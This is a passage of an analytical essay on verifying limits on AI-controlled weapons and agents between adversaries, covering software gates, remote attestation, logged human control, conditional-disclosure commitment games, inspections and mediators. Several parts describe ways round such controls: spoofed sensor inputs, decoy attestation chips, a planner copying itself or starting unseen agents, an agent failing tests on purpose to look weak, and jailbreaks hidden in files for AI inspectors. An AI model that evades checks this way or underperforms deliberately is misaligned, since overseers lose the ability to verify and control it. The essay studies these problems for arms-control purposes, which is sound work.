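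The same layout could work for weapons. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides a military drone into "quarantine zones" that inspectors never open and "verification zones" they can read. Inspectors assume that AI controls everything in the quarantine zones. A checkpoint between the zones, which is a short program, admits instructions only from approved sources. It could accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block an order to fire. Designers can also leave out any physical connection between the AI and the weapon.

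Mittelsteadt wanted to show that a human gives the order to fire, but a checkpoint could also enforce a limit on area, time or number. It would let the owner keep its tactics secret, which matters because inspection can expose weaknesses. Existing weapons may be hard to divide in this way. Mittelsteadt notes that their parts are often highly interconnected and that forcing every instruction through one point could slow them down. He expects such designs to arrive gradually, as armed forces develop new systems.

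### What the gate takes on trust

The proof covers how the gate responds to its inputs, but those inputs may be false. An owner that wants to strike outside the agreed area can leave the gate's code alone and feed it a false position or turn back its clock. The enemy also has a reason to interfere. By faking satellite signals, B could make A's gate place every target outside the area, which would disarm A while A was keeping the agreement. So the gate needs sensors that neither its owner nor its enemy can fool. These requirements conflict, because sealing the sensors against the owner makes it harder for the owner to repair them when the enemy attacks them.

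Limits that depend on recognising targets also weaken the proof. A rule that spares ambulances would probably need a neural network to identify them, and the proof would then show only that the weapon never fires at anything the network labels an ambulance. The gate would again contain an opaque system, which an owner could train to mislabel targets the owner wanted to hit.

A program needs an exact definition of what counts as selecting a target, and two governments may not agree on one. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, criticised the US Defense Department's definition. They asked whether an operator had to move a cursor over the target, or could just say "Go" when only one group of targets was in view.

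In a computer network, the same action can be permitted or forbidden depending on its purpose. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for security flaws, which may be identical whether a defender or an attacker runs it. A gate that checks only the action cannot distinguish the two uses. It could instead enforce a fixed list of machines that the agent may access, which is cruder but checkable.

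The gate also has to cover every means of doing harm. A gate that controls only a drone's missiles does not stop the planner from flying the drone into a building. The gate could also check the flight path, but each addition makes the program longer and the proof harder. *Soteria* halts the agent if an approved action has a result that its description ruled out. For a weapon, halting would come too late to prevent the first mistake, though it could prevent a second.

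### Showing that the weapon runs this code

Once B is satisfied with the text of A's gate, it needs evidence that A's weapon is running it. One problem is that B reads the program in a readable language, while the weapon's chip runs machine code that other software translates from it. With a reproducible build, anyone who translates the same text with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so B can produce the file itself instead of accepting A's. Both sides still have to trust the translation tools, since a malicious one could insert code that the readable text does not contain.

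The sides can compare files using a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from data of any length. Mittelsteadt ran the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through one such formula and got a 64-character hash. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash. An inspector can therefore record a program's hash without keeping a copy of the program.

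A hash identifies a file but does not show which file a distant weapon has loaded. Remote attestation is meant to show that, using evidence that the hardware signs:

1. B sends the weapon a random number that it has never used before.
2. A special part of the weapon's chip computes the hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that should never leave it.
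4. B confirms with the chip maker's published records that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the hash with its own.

The random number prevents A from replaying an old answer. If everything works, B learns that a genuine chip had loaded the inspected gate when it replied, but not that the chip sits between the planner and the weapon. A could keep that chip in a warehouse to answer B's questions while the drone flew with another. Somebody therefore has to inspect the wiring and seal the chip to the weapon. Harack and colleagues treat this pairing of software with a device as a separate stage, between developing the software and activating the weapon. A reply by radio could also reveal the weapon's position.

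*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares attestation with other ways of checking a computation. The table applies its comparison to a gate.

| Method | What it would show | What the opponent must rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded the inspected gate | The chip's maker and its design |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The gate gave this answer to these inputs | The mathematics, and a lot of computing by the prover |
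| Replicated execution | Several computers got the same answer | At least one honest operator, and results that every machine can repeat exactly |
| Statistical checks, such as replaying part of a computation | The declared program probably ran | Evidence weaker than a cryptographic proof |

A zero-knowledge proof lets one side show the other that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. It needs no trusted chip, but it takes far more computing than the original calculation. In 2025, Harack and colleagues considered only the attestation approach fast enough for AI systems at scale, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* still presents the computing required as the main obstacle. A gate makes only a few comparisons per request, so proving its work should take much less computing than proving a large network's. The proof would still not show whether the inputs were true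 or whether the weapon acted on the gate's decision.

Trust in chips is the harder problem between rival states. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online forum post, claims that decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could get around checks built into or attached to chips.

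Some recent designs try to do without a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that enters or leaves a data centre. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, and devices record hashes of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data for any hash and have a secure facility examine it. The two sides generate random numbers together, using a protocol that neither can rig. The design also has to block hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

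An outside recorder suits a data center, where the cables are easy to find. A drone communicates by radio and may fight out of contact for hours, so an outside device can't record its decisions as they happen. A gate on a weapon would probably have to rely on its own sealed chip.

### Keeping the code in place until the fight ends

A's owner could pass every inspection and load different software an hour later. For this reason, Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) argues that inspectors cannot confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack by itself, even if armed forces let them read its software. Mittelsteadt suggests that a device on the weapon could recompute the hash from time to time and broadcast it. Another device could monitor the faint radiation that a computer emits as it runs, since an unexpected pattern might reveal new code. Both devices would detect a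 change in the software but would not stop the owner from making it.

Storing the gate in memory that nobody can rewrite would be a stronger lock, but then nobody could fix a mistake found during the fight. A compromise is to freeze the program but allow changes to a few numbers, such as the boundary, the end time and the maximum count. The gate could let its owner tighten the limit alone but require both principals' signatures to loosen it. It is easy to check that 30 strikes is stricter than 40, whereas checking that a new version of the program is never looser than the old one would need a new proof.

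Engineers could also bypass the gate by rewiring the weapon, or a crew could fire it by hand. No gate will stop an owner with tools and unlimited time, but it may only have to hold for a limited time. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Mittelsteadt quotes, described effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. A gate that takes two days to remove will hold through a one-day fight, but if removal takes an hour, B needs to notice within the hour.

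A principal could also replace the inspected planner with a newer one, and a capable planner might copy itself or set up another agent that no inspector has seen. This is a good reason to attach the limit to the weapon rather than the agent. A gate on a missile launcher works the same way whichever planner sends the command to fire, but it cannot cover a launcher that the owner builds later.

### Weapons the gate does not cover

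Even a perfect gate on every inspected weapon does little to limit B's use of force if B has uninspected weapons. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules from verifying that it has no undeclared uses. The second task requires evidence that something does not exist, which a state cannot supply by handing over a file.

Work on AI agreements shows how hard this is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a system that monitors what AI chips are doing. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so the system could give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant groups of chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a drone needs much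 less computing power than they provide. Mittelsteadt proposes looking for AI chips inside weapons, but a small drone may be able to run its AI on an ordinary processor.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed that states register every remotely operated weapon with an international body. Registration alone would not reveal weapons that a state left out, but they thought secrecy would be hard to sustain because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which is difficult to hide. That argument was reasonable for a large new missile system in 2013, but it is weaker for software that an owner can test in simulation and load onto drones it already has.

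Coverage matters less for a limit on place or time than for a cap on strikes. If a drone strikes beyond an agreed river, a victim who can identify the attacker can see the violation whether or not the drone was declared. Identifying the attacker is often difficult in a computer network, where a hidden agent might look like an unrelated criminal.

Allies create a similar problem. A could keep its own drones within the limit and send target coordinates to an ally, or to another of its own agents that has no gate. The two sides could agree that A is responsible for any attack by its allies. But an ally that wanted a larger war could then start one by breaking A's limit, and so could an outsider that passed as an ally.

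### Older locks and inspections

In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links. A crew cannot arm the weapon without a code from higher authority, which protects against a rogue officer, a thief or an ally acting alone. The lock doesn't bind the government that holds the code, so it gave the Soviet Union no assurance of American restraint. A limit between enemies would have to stop the owner from exceeding it alone, as the two-signature rule for loosening a gate would.

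Self-deactivating mines are closer to what two opponents need. The 1996 version of the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable the rest, so that no more than one in a thousand activated mines still works after 120 days. The backup can be as simple as a battery that runs out. Once the mines are laid, the limit takes effect without any further decision by the owner, who cannot recharge mines lying in enemy territory. However, the rule does not stop the owner from laying more mines, and an enemy cannot easily confirm the failure rates.

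Arms-control inspectors have done best when they could measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts developed equipment that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off, and each side could trust the reading without relying on the other's word.

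An autonomous mode in a drone has no comparable signature. As Altmann points out, the same aircraft can attack under remote control or by itself, and only the software differs. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

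### Checking human control after the attack

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to enforce a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They concluded that proving a weapon had no autonomous mode was virtually impossible, so they suggested checking each attack afterwards.

The operator's console records the images shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record. A device next to the console, called a "glass box" because its design would be public, stores only a hash of the record and the time of the command. The console then sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also detects when the weapon fires. The console's time must come before the weapon's, and a matching hash on the weapon shows that the console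 and the weapon were in contact at the time of the attack.

Inspectors from an international body collect the hashes at intervals. If they find an attack suspicious, they can demand the original record and recompute its hash. If the state has altered even one bit, the hashes will not match. Altmann's 2024 version also lets inspectors choose attacks at random, and lets states delay handing over the records for months, probably no more than about a year, so that they no longer help an enemy. Suspiciously fast reactions, or swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators, could also prompt a request.

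The same method would suit a bounded limit, with the gate's inputs and decisions replacing the operator's video. If A makes 40 strikes, four of them outside the agreed area, and inspectors examine ten records at random, they have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. But this would happen after the fight, when B can no longer respond in kind, so deterrence has to come from a penalty, perhaps imposed by an outside body. Unanswered escalation gains 20 in our example, so with a 70% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed about 29.

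The hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but not that the record was true when the console made it. A state could have the operator on camera approve whatever the machine proposed. With today's software, it might even generate the video during the attack. A weapon without a glass box would leave no record at all. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and that weapons which destroy themselves in the attack need different rules. He regards political will as the main hurdle, and technology and cost as minor ones.

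### How far verification had got by 2026

Most recent work concerns the data centres where companies train and run large AI models, an appealing place to start because computing hardware is physical. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising places to verify what AI developers do. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed adding mechanisms to AI chips that would check and enforce agreed rules, with open designs that could resist tampering even by a state. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to chips, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms to replace some of the inspections.

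These remain mostly proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules, and notes that engineers have largely not examined those invoked in policy proposals. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six fairly independent layers of verification, from chip features to interviews and whistleblower protection. Their analysis covers thousands of chips used for months at a time, so a single armed drone falls far outside it.

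Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could do so after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated verification "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after the same five years. Much of the difficulty is political, because the openness that would reassure an enemy also makes a weapon less secure. The older foundation of nuclear arms control is also weakening. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

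Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a limit on an AI system's use of force that an adversary verified. States have verified each other's missiles, but those inspections established which weapons existed, not what software would do with them. Systems such as *Tether* and *ActGov* enforce rules on an agent for the benefit of the agent's own operator. In the nearest case between separate organisations, which Lawfare describes, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data that none of them revealed. They were cooperating, and no use of force was involved.

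To close this gap, Altmann suggests that researchers could first build the glass boxes and test them in simulation, and that states would then have to cooperate on hardware trials. One of his models is the United Kingdom–Norway Initiative, in which a state with nuclear weapons and one without them practised verifying the dismantling of a warhead. In a similar exercise for a gate, one team could try to prove that a drone will respect a boundary, while another tries to make it cross the boundary without the first team noticing.

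## Setting a limit when each side is unsure how strong the other is

Inspecting an opponent's program shows what it will do with its weapons, but not how well they work. Two agents could fully understand each other's code, prove that it controls every weapon they own, and still fail to agree on a limit because one is stronger than the other thinks.

### A limit the stronger side refuses

Suppose agent A would win 80% of all-out wars against agent B, and B doesn't know this. If both sides keep to the limit, each still has an even chance of winning. An all-out war is worth 80 − 30 = 50 to A and 20 − 30 = −10 to B. The limit is worth 40 to A, so A has no reason to accept it.

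A better limit would let A make more strikes than B, so that A won 60% of limited fights. A would then get 60 − 10 = 50, the same as in an all-out war, and B would get 40 − 10 = 30, which is 40 more than in an all-out war. A slightly higher chance of winning would give A a reason to agree.

B doesn't know whether it faces this strong A or an ordinary one that would win only half of all-out wars. If B offers the 60% limit, either kind of A accepts and B gets 30. If B offers an even limit, an ordinary A accepts and B gets 40, but a strong A fights and B gets −10. When the chance of a strong A is r, the even limit is worth 40 − 50r to B, which is more than 30 as long as r is below 0.2. So if one A in ten is strong, B does best to offer the even limit, which is worth 35 on average, even though this leads to all-out war one time in ten. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay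 on highly capable AI systems, similarly describes how private information can lead a side to go to war because its opponent will probably give in.

A could tell B that it is strong, but an ordinary A would gain 10 by making the same claim. Fearon saw this problem in Japan's position before 1904. Without proof, an arrangement can keep A honest only by making the claim risky. Suppose a claim of strength got A the 60% limit two times in three and set off an all-out war one time in three. An ordinary A would expect 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 20 = 40 from lying, the same as from telling the truth, and a strong A would get 50 either way. Nobody would gain by lying, but a third of the encounters with strong agents would still end in all-out war.

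### Proof that exposes a weakness

If A could prove its strength, B would often end up knowing it. Suppose A's chance of winning an all-out war could be 80%, 65% or 50%. An A at 80% would prove it to get a better limit. B would then know that a silent A had at most a 65% chance, and would offer it less. That gives an A at 65% a reason to prove its strength too, so B can infer that an A that still stays silent is at 50%. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if proof takes substantial resources, or if B is unsure whether A is able to provide it.

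*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies a case where unravelling fails for another reason. A country could prove its military strength by letting inspectors measure it, but the inspectors would also discover which of two places has the country's weak point.

In our example, the weak point could be an unprotected control server in one of A's two data centres. If B makes a surprise attack on the right data centre, B gains 20 and A loses 40. If B attacks the wrong one, B loses 30. B's expected payoff from guessing is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so B attacks neither. If A let inspectors in, it would get the 60% limit, worth 50, but then lose 40 when B struck the server, leaving it with 10. A does better by keeping the server's location secret and fighting the all-out war, which is worth 50. DiGiovanni and Clifton find that when strong countries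 are rare enough, war is the only equilibrium for them, even though they could prove everything.

### Programs that disclose on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional too. Each side chooses a device with two parts, one that determines what the side does and one that determines whether it discloses its private information. Both parts can depend on the opponent's device. A's device would disclose A's strength and weak point only if B's device was bound to keep the agreed limit and leave the weak point alone. Against any other device, it would disclose nothing and escalate.

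They prove a folk theorem for this game, extending the earlier results to hidden information. The game's equilibria produce every feasible set of payoffs that is "interim individually rational", and no others. This means that each side, knowing its own strength but not its opponent's, expects at least what it could get if the opponent punished it while hiding its own strength. In our example, a strong A must get at least 50 and an ordinary A at least 20. With one strong A in ten, all-out war is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 to B. Giving strong agents the 60% limit and ordinary ones the even limit is worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 39 to B, so this arrangement meets all these conditions and avoids all-out war.

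An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges covered devices that could not disclose anything. It allowed only payoffs that gave no side a reason to lie about itself. That requirement caused the wars with strong agents described above, and verified disclosure removes it.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. A side can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Each side knows its own strength exactly, and both start with the same beliefs about how common each kind of opponent is. They choose their devices at the same time and can base their actions on a random signal they both trust. Like the earlier folk theorems, it does not predict which arrangement rivals would choose.

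The devices in the proof recognise each other by identity, so they are as brittle as the exact-copy rule. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulation rule into a program that can replace them. In the version of their paper published in 2023, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the program works roughly like this for two sides:

```
DISCLOSURE RULE
to decide whether to disclose:
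    with probability ε: disclose
    otherwise, run the opponent's program and disclose
        if it would disclose too and play its part
        (keeping the limit, or punishing a breach)

to decide on force:
    run the opponent's program
    if it would not disclose: escalate
    with probability ε: keep the agreed limit
    otherwise: keep the limit if the opponent would,
        and escalate if it would not
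```

Programs at the same depth in the chain of simulations share a random number, so they all stop together. The chain is certain to end once two levels in a row draw a number below ε. With ε = 0.1, this takes about 110 levels on average, compared with ten for the simulation rule, and each program can start two more at every level. The programs have no access to their depth, so they cannot distinguish a simulation from the real fight.

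A side that cheats can still gain a little, because the program sometimes cooperates without checking. The paper shows that the gain is at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), where u is the highest payoff any side can get. If u is 60, the bound is about 14 when ε is 0.1 and 1.2 when ε is 0.01. These lapses are more harmful when they reveal secrets, because A can respond to an escalation but cannot take back what B has learned. A program with ε = 0.1 would reveal A's weak point to a hostile opponent one time in ten.

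A's source code may also contain the secrets the program is supposed to protect. One remedy in the paper is to keep the strategy and the private data in separate modules and show only the strategy. Another is a secure box in which copies of both agents read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies can report only what each device would do and disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. This method needs no referee, but both sides have to trust the box, which poses the same problem as trusting a chip.

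Nobody has built such a system for armed opponents. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes its framework as an ideal that today's institutions and AI systems cannot meet, and warns that separately trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that having to reveal source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations.

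### When inspection changes the balance of power

Conditional disclosure protects A only if B's program controls everything B could use to exploit the secret. If B's generals learn where A's weak point is, they could attack it with weapons the program doesn't govern, or after the agreement ends. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses what happens when a state cannot bind itself to ignore what it learns from inspections.

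In their model, one state might secretly build a new weapon while another watches for it. In each period the secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and the watcher notices it with probability τ. S is the surplus the two sides save by having a deal, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. As in Powell's condition, δ is the weight on the next period. The state has no reason to cheat if:

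δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the net gain from trying to cheat. The left-hand side is what the cheat stands to lose, because the deal ends if the weapon appears or the watcher notices the attempt. Inspections raise τ and so make cheating less attractive. But the watcher must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the need to deter cheating the transparency requirement, and the limit on what the watcher learns the security requirement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting cheating was.

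The two requirements can conflict in our example of two equally strong agents, where a check has to catch half of all cheats. Suppose an inspection that caught every cheat by A would also raise B's chance of winning an all-out war from 50% to 80% if B attacked first, and that a partial inspection would raise it proportionally. If an inspection catches a share x of cheats, attacking is then worth 20 + 30x to B. This stays below the 40 from restraint until x reaches two-thirds, so any inspection that catches between 50% and 67% of cheats would satisfy both sides. If a complete inspection raised B's chance to 95%, B would attack once x passed 44%, and no inspection would be both thorough enough for B and safe enough for A.

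Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in three periods of rivalry, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

| Negotiation | Could a rival check without inspections? | What inspections threatened to expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, between the world wars | Yes, since yards took years to build them in the open | Nothing, as the treaties did without inspections | Treaties |
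| Armies and air forces, same period | No, since states could quickly turn conscripts and civilian factories to war | Britain's depleted stocks and American defences in the Philippines | No agreement |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | How Saddam Hussein protected himself | No agreement, then invasion |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, since the launchers were mobile | Designs of permitted missiles and American stealth technology | No agreement |
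| The same missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, after negotiators narrowed the inspections | INF Treaty |

Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons by 2003, though it planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, because the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The security office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not examine the programmes without learning about his protection. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could presume a breach when a party refuses inspection, as nuclear non-proliferation does. Between armed agents, such a rule would sometimes punish a side that was complying and only protecting a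 weak point.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, so they show that the trade-off arises in very different settings, but not how often it decides the outcome. The model suggests that AI agents would face a severe version of this trade-off. Inspections reveal more when a weapon is small, quick to produce and hard to distinguish from civilian equipment, and when it is kept near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on cyber weapons to be harder to check from outside than limits on equally powerful warships. An agent's rules, tactics and list of known flaws in its opponent's systems might all be stored on one computer.

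### Getting an answer without seeing the data

The negotiators of the INF Treaty reduced the trade-off between verification and secrecy by limiting what inspectors had to learn. Inspectors at a Soviet factory only needed to determine whether a departing missile was of the banned type, and they could do this with a sensor that did not reveal the design of the permitted missiles.

Software could in principle do the same for strength. Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to let several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. Our agents could use it to check whether A would win at least 80% of all-out wars. If it would, A would get the 60% limit, and otherwise both sides would get the even limit. B would learn nothing about the control server. Clifton notes that once a side can disclose its strength separately from its secret technology,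 unravelling works again, so the agents might not need conditional disclosure.

Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one location among more than a million, so the two sides would have to settle the list of questions before either learned any of the answers. They would also need to agree on a formula that turns forces into chances of winning, which may be as contentious as the limit itself.

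The calculation can be correct even when its inputs are false. For example, A could enter 400 drones when it has 200. Skill is harder to exaggerate in a test, because an agent that cannot break into a practice network will fail. However, A could submit a better model for the test than the one it could keep running throughout a war. An agent that wants to look weak, perhaps to keep an attack secret, can fail on purpose.

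The answer may help the opponent. Coe and Vaynman cite models in which a state hides its strength, even if that leads to war, because its rival would use this knowledge to prepare a defence. If B learned that A was strong and spent the next week strengthening its network, A's 80% might fall to 60%, and A would regret having answered.

Some questions need judgement, such as whether a body of code contains a usable attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having an AI system read the sensitive material and release only a harmless conclusion. The report estimates that this is one to four years away. It warns that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that such inspectors would need to resist jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model break its rules. A side under inspection could hide a jailbreak in its files. The inspector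 would also need a computer that neither side could tamper with. Baker and colleagues list small, jointly guarded computing clusters among the things that states have yet to build.

Yes-or-no answers therefore seem most promising for facts that both sides can count or measure, such as how many launchers a side has. They are much less reliable for how well an agent fights, which is probably what the two sides most want to know.

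### Strength that nobody has measured

All these methods assume that A knows how strong it is. Suppose instead that A has a cyber tool it has never used against B. If the tool works, A would win 80% of all-out wars, and if it doesn't, A would win half. If both sides think the tool has a 50% chance of working, A expects to win 65% of the time, so an all-out war is worth 35 to A. The even limit is worth 40, so A accepts it. Hidden strength prevents agreement when one side knows more than the other, so agreement can be easier when both are equally unsure.

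Political uncertainty may sometimes have a similar effect on states. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book arguing that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. The parallel is loose because that uncertainty is about governments, not weapons.

Shared ignorance about whether the tool works no longer helps when the two sides disagree about how likely it is to work. A prefers an all-out war to the even limit if it thinks the tool has more than a two-thirds chance of working. If A's engineers put the chance at 90% and B's put it at 10%, A expects 77 − 30 = 47 from the war and refuses the limit. Conditional disclosure can't settle this, because A isn't hiding anything and the two sides are drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. The folk theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that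 both sides start with the same beliefs.

Testing the tool on B's network would settle the argument, but it would also show B which flaw the tool exploits, and B would fix it. The two sides could instead run the tool inside a secure box against a copy of B's network and release only whether it succeeded. But B would have to supply an accurate copy, and it would benefit from supplying one without the flaw. Some strengths may also be too complicated to summarise. Clifton suggests that running expensive simulations of a very complex AI system might be the only way to learn how willing it is to fight.

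The fight itself may show whether A's tool works. Suppose both sides think the chance is 50% and accept the even limit, and A then discovers that the tool works. An all-out war is now worth 50 to A, so A escalates and B gets −10. At the outset, B should therefore value the even limit at only 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15. If the two sides agreed in advance to raise A's odds of winning to 60% once the tool was shown to work, B would expect 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 35.

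### Strength that grows after the agreement

A principal can also make its agent stronger during the fight by installing a new model. Suppose A is ordinary today, but B believes there is a probability g that an update will soon let A win 80% of all-out wars. Under an even limit that never changes, B would get 40 if the update failed and −10 if it succeeded, an average of 40 − 50g. An all-out war today is worth 20 to B, so B does better by attacking before the update arrives if g is above 0.4.

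Conditional disclosure doesn't prevent this attack. Even if A honestly disclosed its current strength, B would still fear how strong A would be after its update. If A also disclosed its plans for the update, B might attack sooner. Powell described this kind of commitment problem, in which power shifts so quickly that promises made before the shift may not hold after it. The two sides need terms that will still suit both after the shift.

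A renegotiation clause is one way to write such terms. If the clause raises A's odds within the limit to 60% after a successful update, B gets at least 30 and has no reason to attack first. But an A that would win a share p of all-out wars needs odds of p − 0.2 within the limit, which leaves B with 110 − 100p. When p is above 0.9, this is less than the 20 B could get by fighting today, so if B is sure that A will become that strong, it will not accept the limit even with the clause.

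The clause also gives each side a reason to become stronger. An update that raises A's chance from 50% to 80% is worth 10 to A, so A will spend up to 10 on it, even if it only moves part of the prize from B to A. Similarly, states in Coe and Vaynman's model arm because a stronger state can demand a better settlement. Clifton mentions that the rising side could instead commit not to grow much stronger, or compensate the other side for its weaker position. A ban on updates would remove the wasted effort, but B would have to check that A was not secretly training or installing a new model.

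The two sides could also agree on the limit for a short period and renew it. Suppose A's chance in an all-out war starts at 50% and rises by 3 percentage points a day. An even limit holds until A's chance passes 70%, which happens on the seventh day. A limit with a ten-day term would fail before it expired. One renewed each day would have to account for only one day's change at a time, and could raise A's odds to 51% on the seventh day and to 60% by the tenth.

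Short terms also have drawbacks. Each renewal requires new evidence of strength, which gradually reveals more about each side. Short terms work only if power shifts slowly enough for the next renewal to account for it, but a software update can take effect in minutes. A side that expects the next renewal to fail also has a reason to escalate just before the old limit runs out. The two programs could reduce that danger by keeping the old limit in force during a notice period while the principals negotiate, provided neither side could gain a decisive advantage in that time.

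Clifton raises a timing problem that no clause in an agreement can fix. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or build successors that others can inspect. A developer that slowed down to make its agents more transparent could also fall behind its rivals when that mattered most. Modest improvements in agents' ability to make credible commitments would not necessarily help at first either, because they might encourage agents to commit to more threats.

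## Using a third party to check, hold deposits or punish

Opponents that cannot inspect each other, or that would expose a weak point by allowing inspection, can bring in an outsider, such as a neutral state, an international body or a machine that both sides have examined. The outsider can check, hold deposits or punish, and these jobs need different powers and different kinds of trust.

| Job | What the outsider needs | What both sides must trust it to do |
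|---|---|---|
| Certify that each side's program keeps to the limit | Access to both programs and the skill to judge them | Read the programs correctly, report honestly and keep secrets |
| Hold a deposit and take it from a side that breaches the limit | Control of the money and evidence of breaches | Return the money to honest sides and reject false evidence |
| Use force against a side that breaches the limit | Enough force to hurt either side, and a reason to use it | Act when a breach happens and hold back otherwise |

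A certifier reads both programs in private and tells each side whether the other's program respects the limit. A never hands its code to B, and the certifier needs no money or weapons. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes Tennenholtz's program game similarly, with a third party that obtains the players' code and reveals it before anyone acts. Armed opponents would probably want the certifier to release only its verdict. In our example, the certifier must catch at least half of all cheats, as B's own check would have to. It must also establish that the certified program is the one controlling the weapons.

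Different third parties could check compliance, hold deposits and punish breaches. A body that both judged breaches and kept the forfeited deposits would gain by falsely finding breaches.

### Letting a mediator choose

Game theorists have studied an outsider that chooses actions for the players who ask it to. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, call it a mediator. It announces in advance how it will act, and its choice can depend on who has joined. It cannot force anyone to join, and a player that stays out makes its own move. For our two agents, the rule could be:

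```
MEDIATOR RULE
if both sides have joined:
    use limited force for both
if only one side has joined:
    escalate on behalf of that side
```

The table gives the payoff to the agent in the left-hand column.

| | Opponent joins | Opponent stays out and holds back | Opponent stays out and escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| **Stay out and hold back** | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| **Stay out and escalate** | 20 | 60 | 20 |

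Joining is at least as good as either alternative whatever the opponent does, and better than both if the opponent joins too. Both sides joining is a mediated equilibrium because neither gains by leaving. Each side only has to understand the mediator's rule, which is a few lines long and the same for everyone, instead of reading the other's code. For ten agents, reading each other's programs would take 90 readings, while reading the mediator's rule takes ten.

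*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formally defines a mediator as the set of messages that each agent may send it and a plan, possibly random, for every group of agents that might join. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a mediator that accepts only the message "I join" can produce every mediated equilibrium, so more elaborate messages add nothing. They also showed that in a symmetric game, where all players face the same options and payoffs, some mediated equilibrium achieves the highest total payoff, which in our example is the 80 from mutual restraint. This result doesn't cover games where one side is stronger. For example, an agent that expects 50 from an all-out war won't join a mediator that offers it 40.

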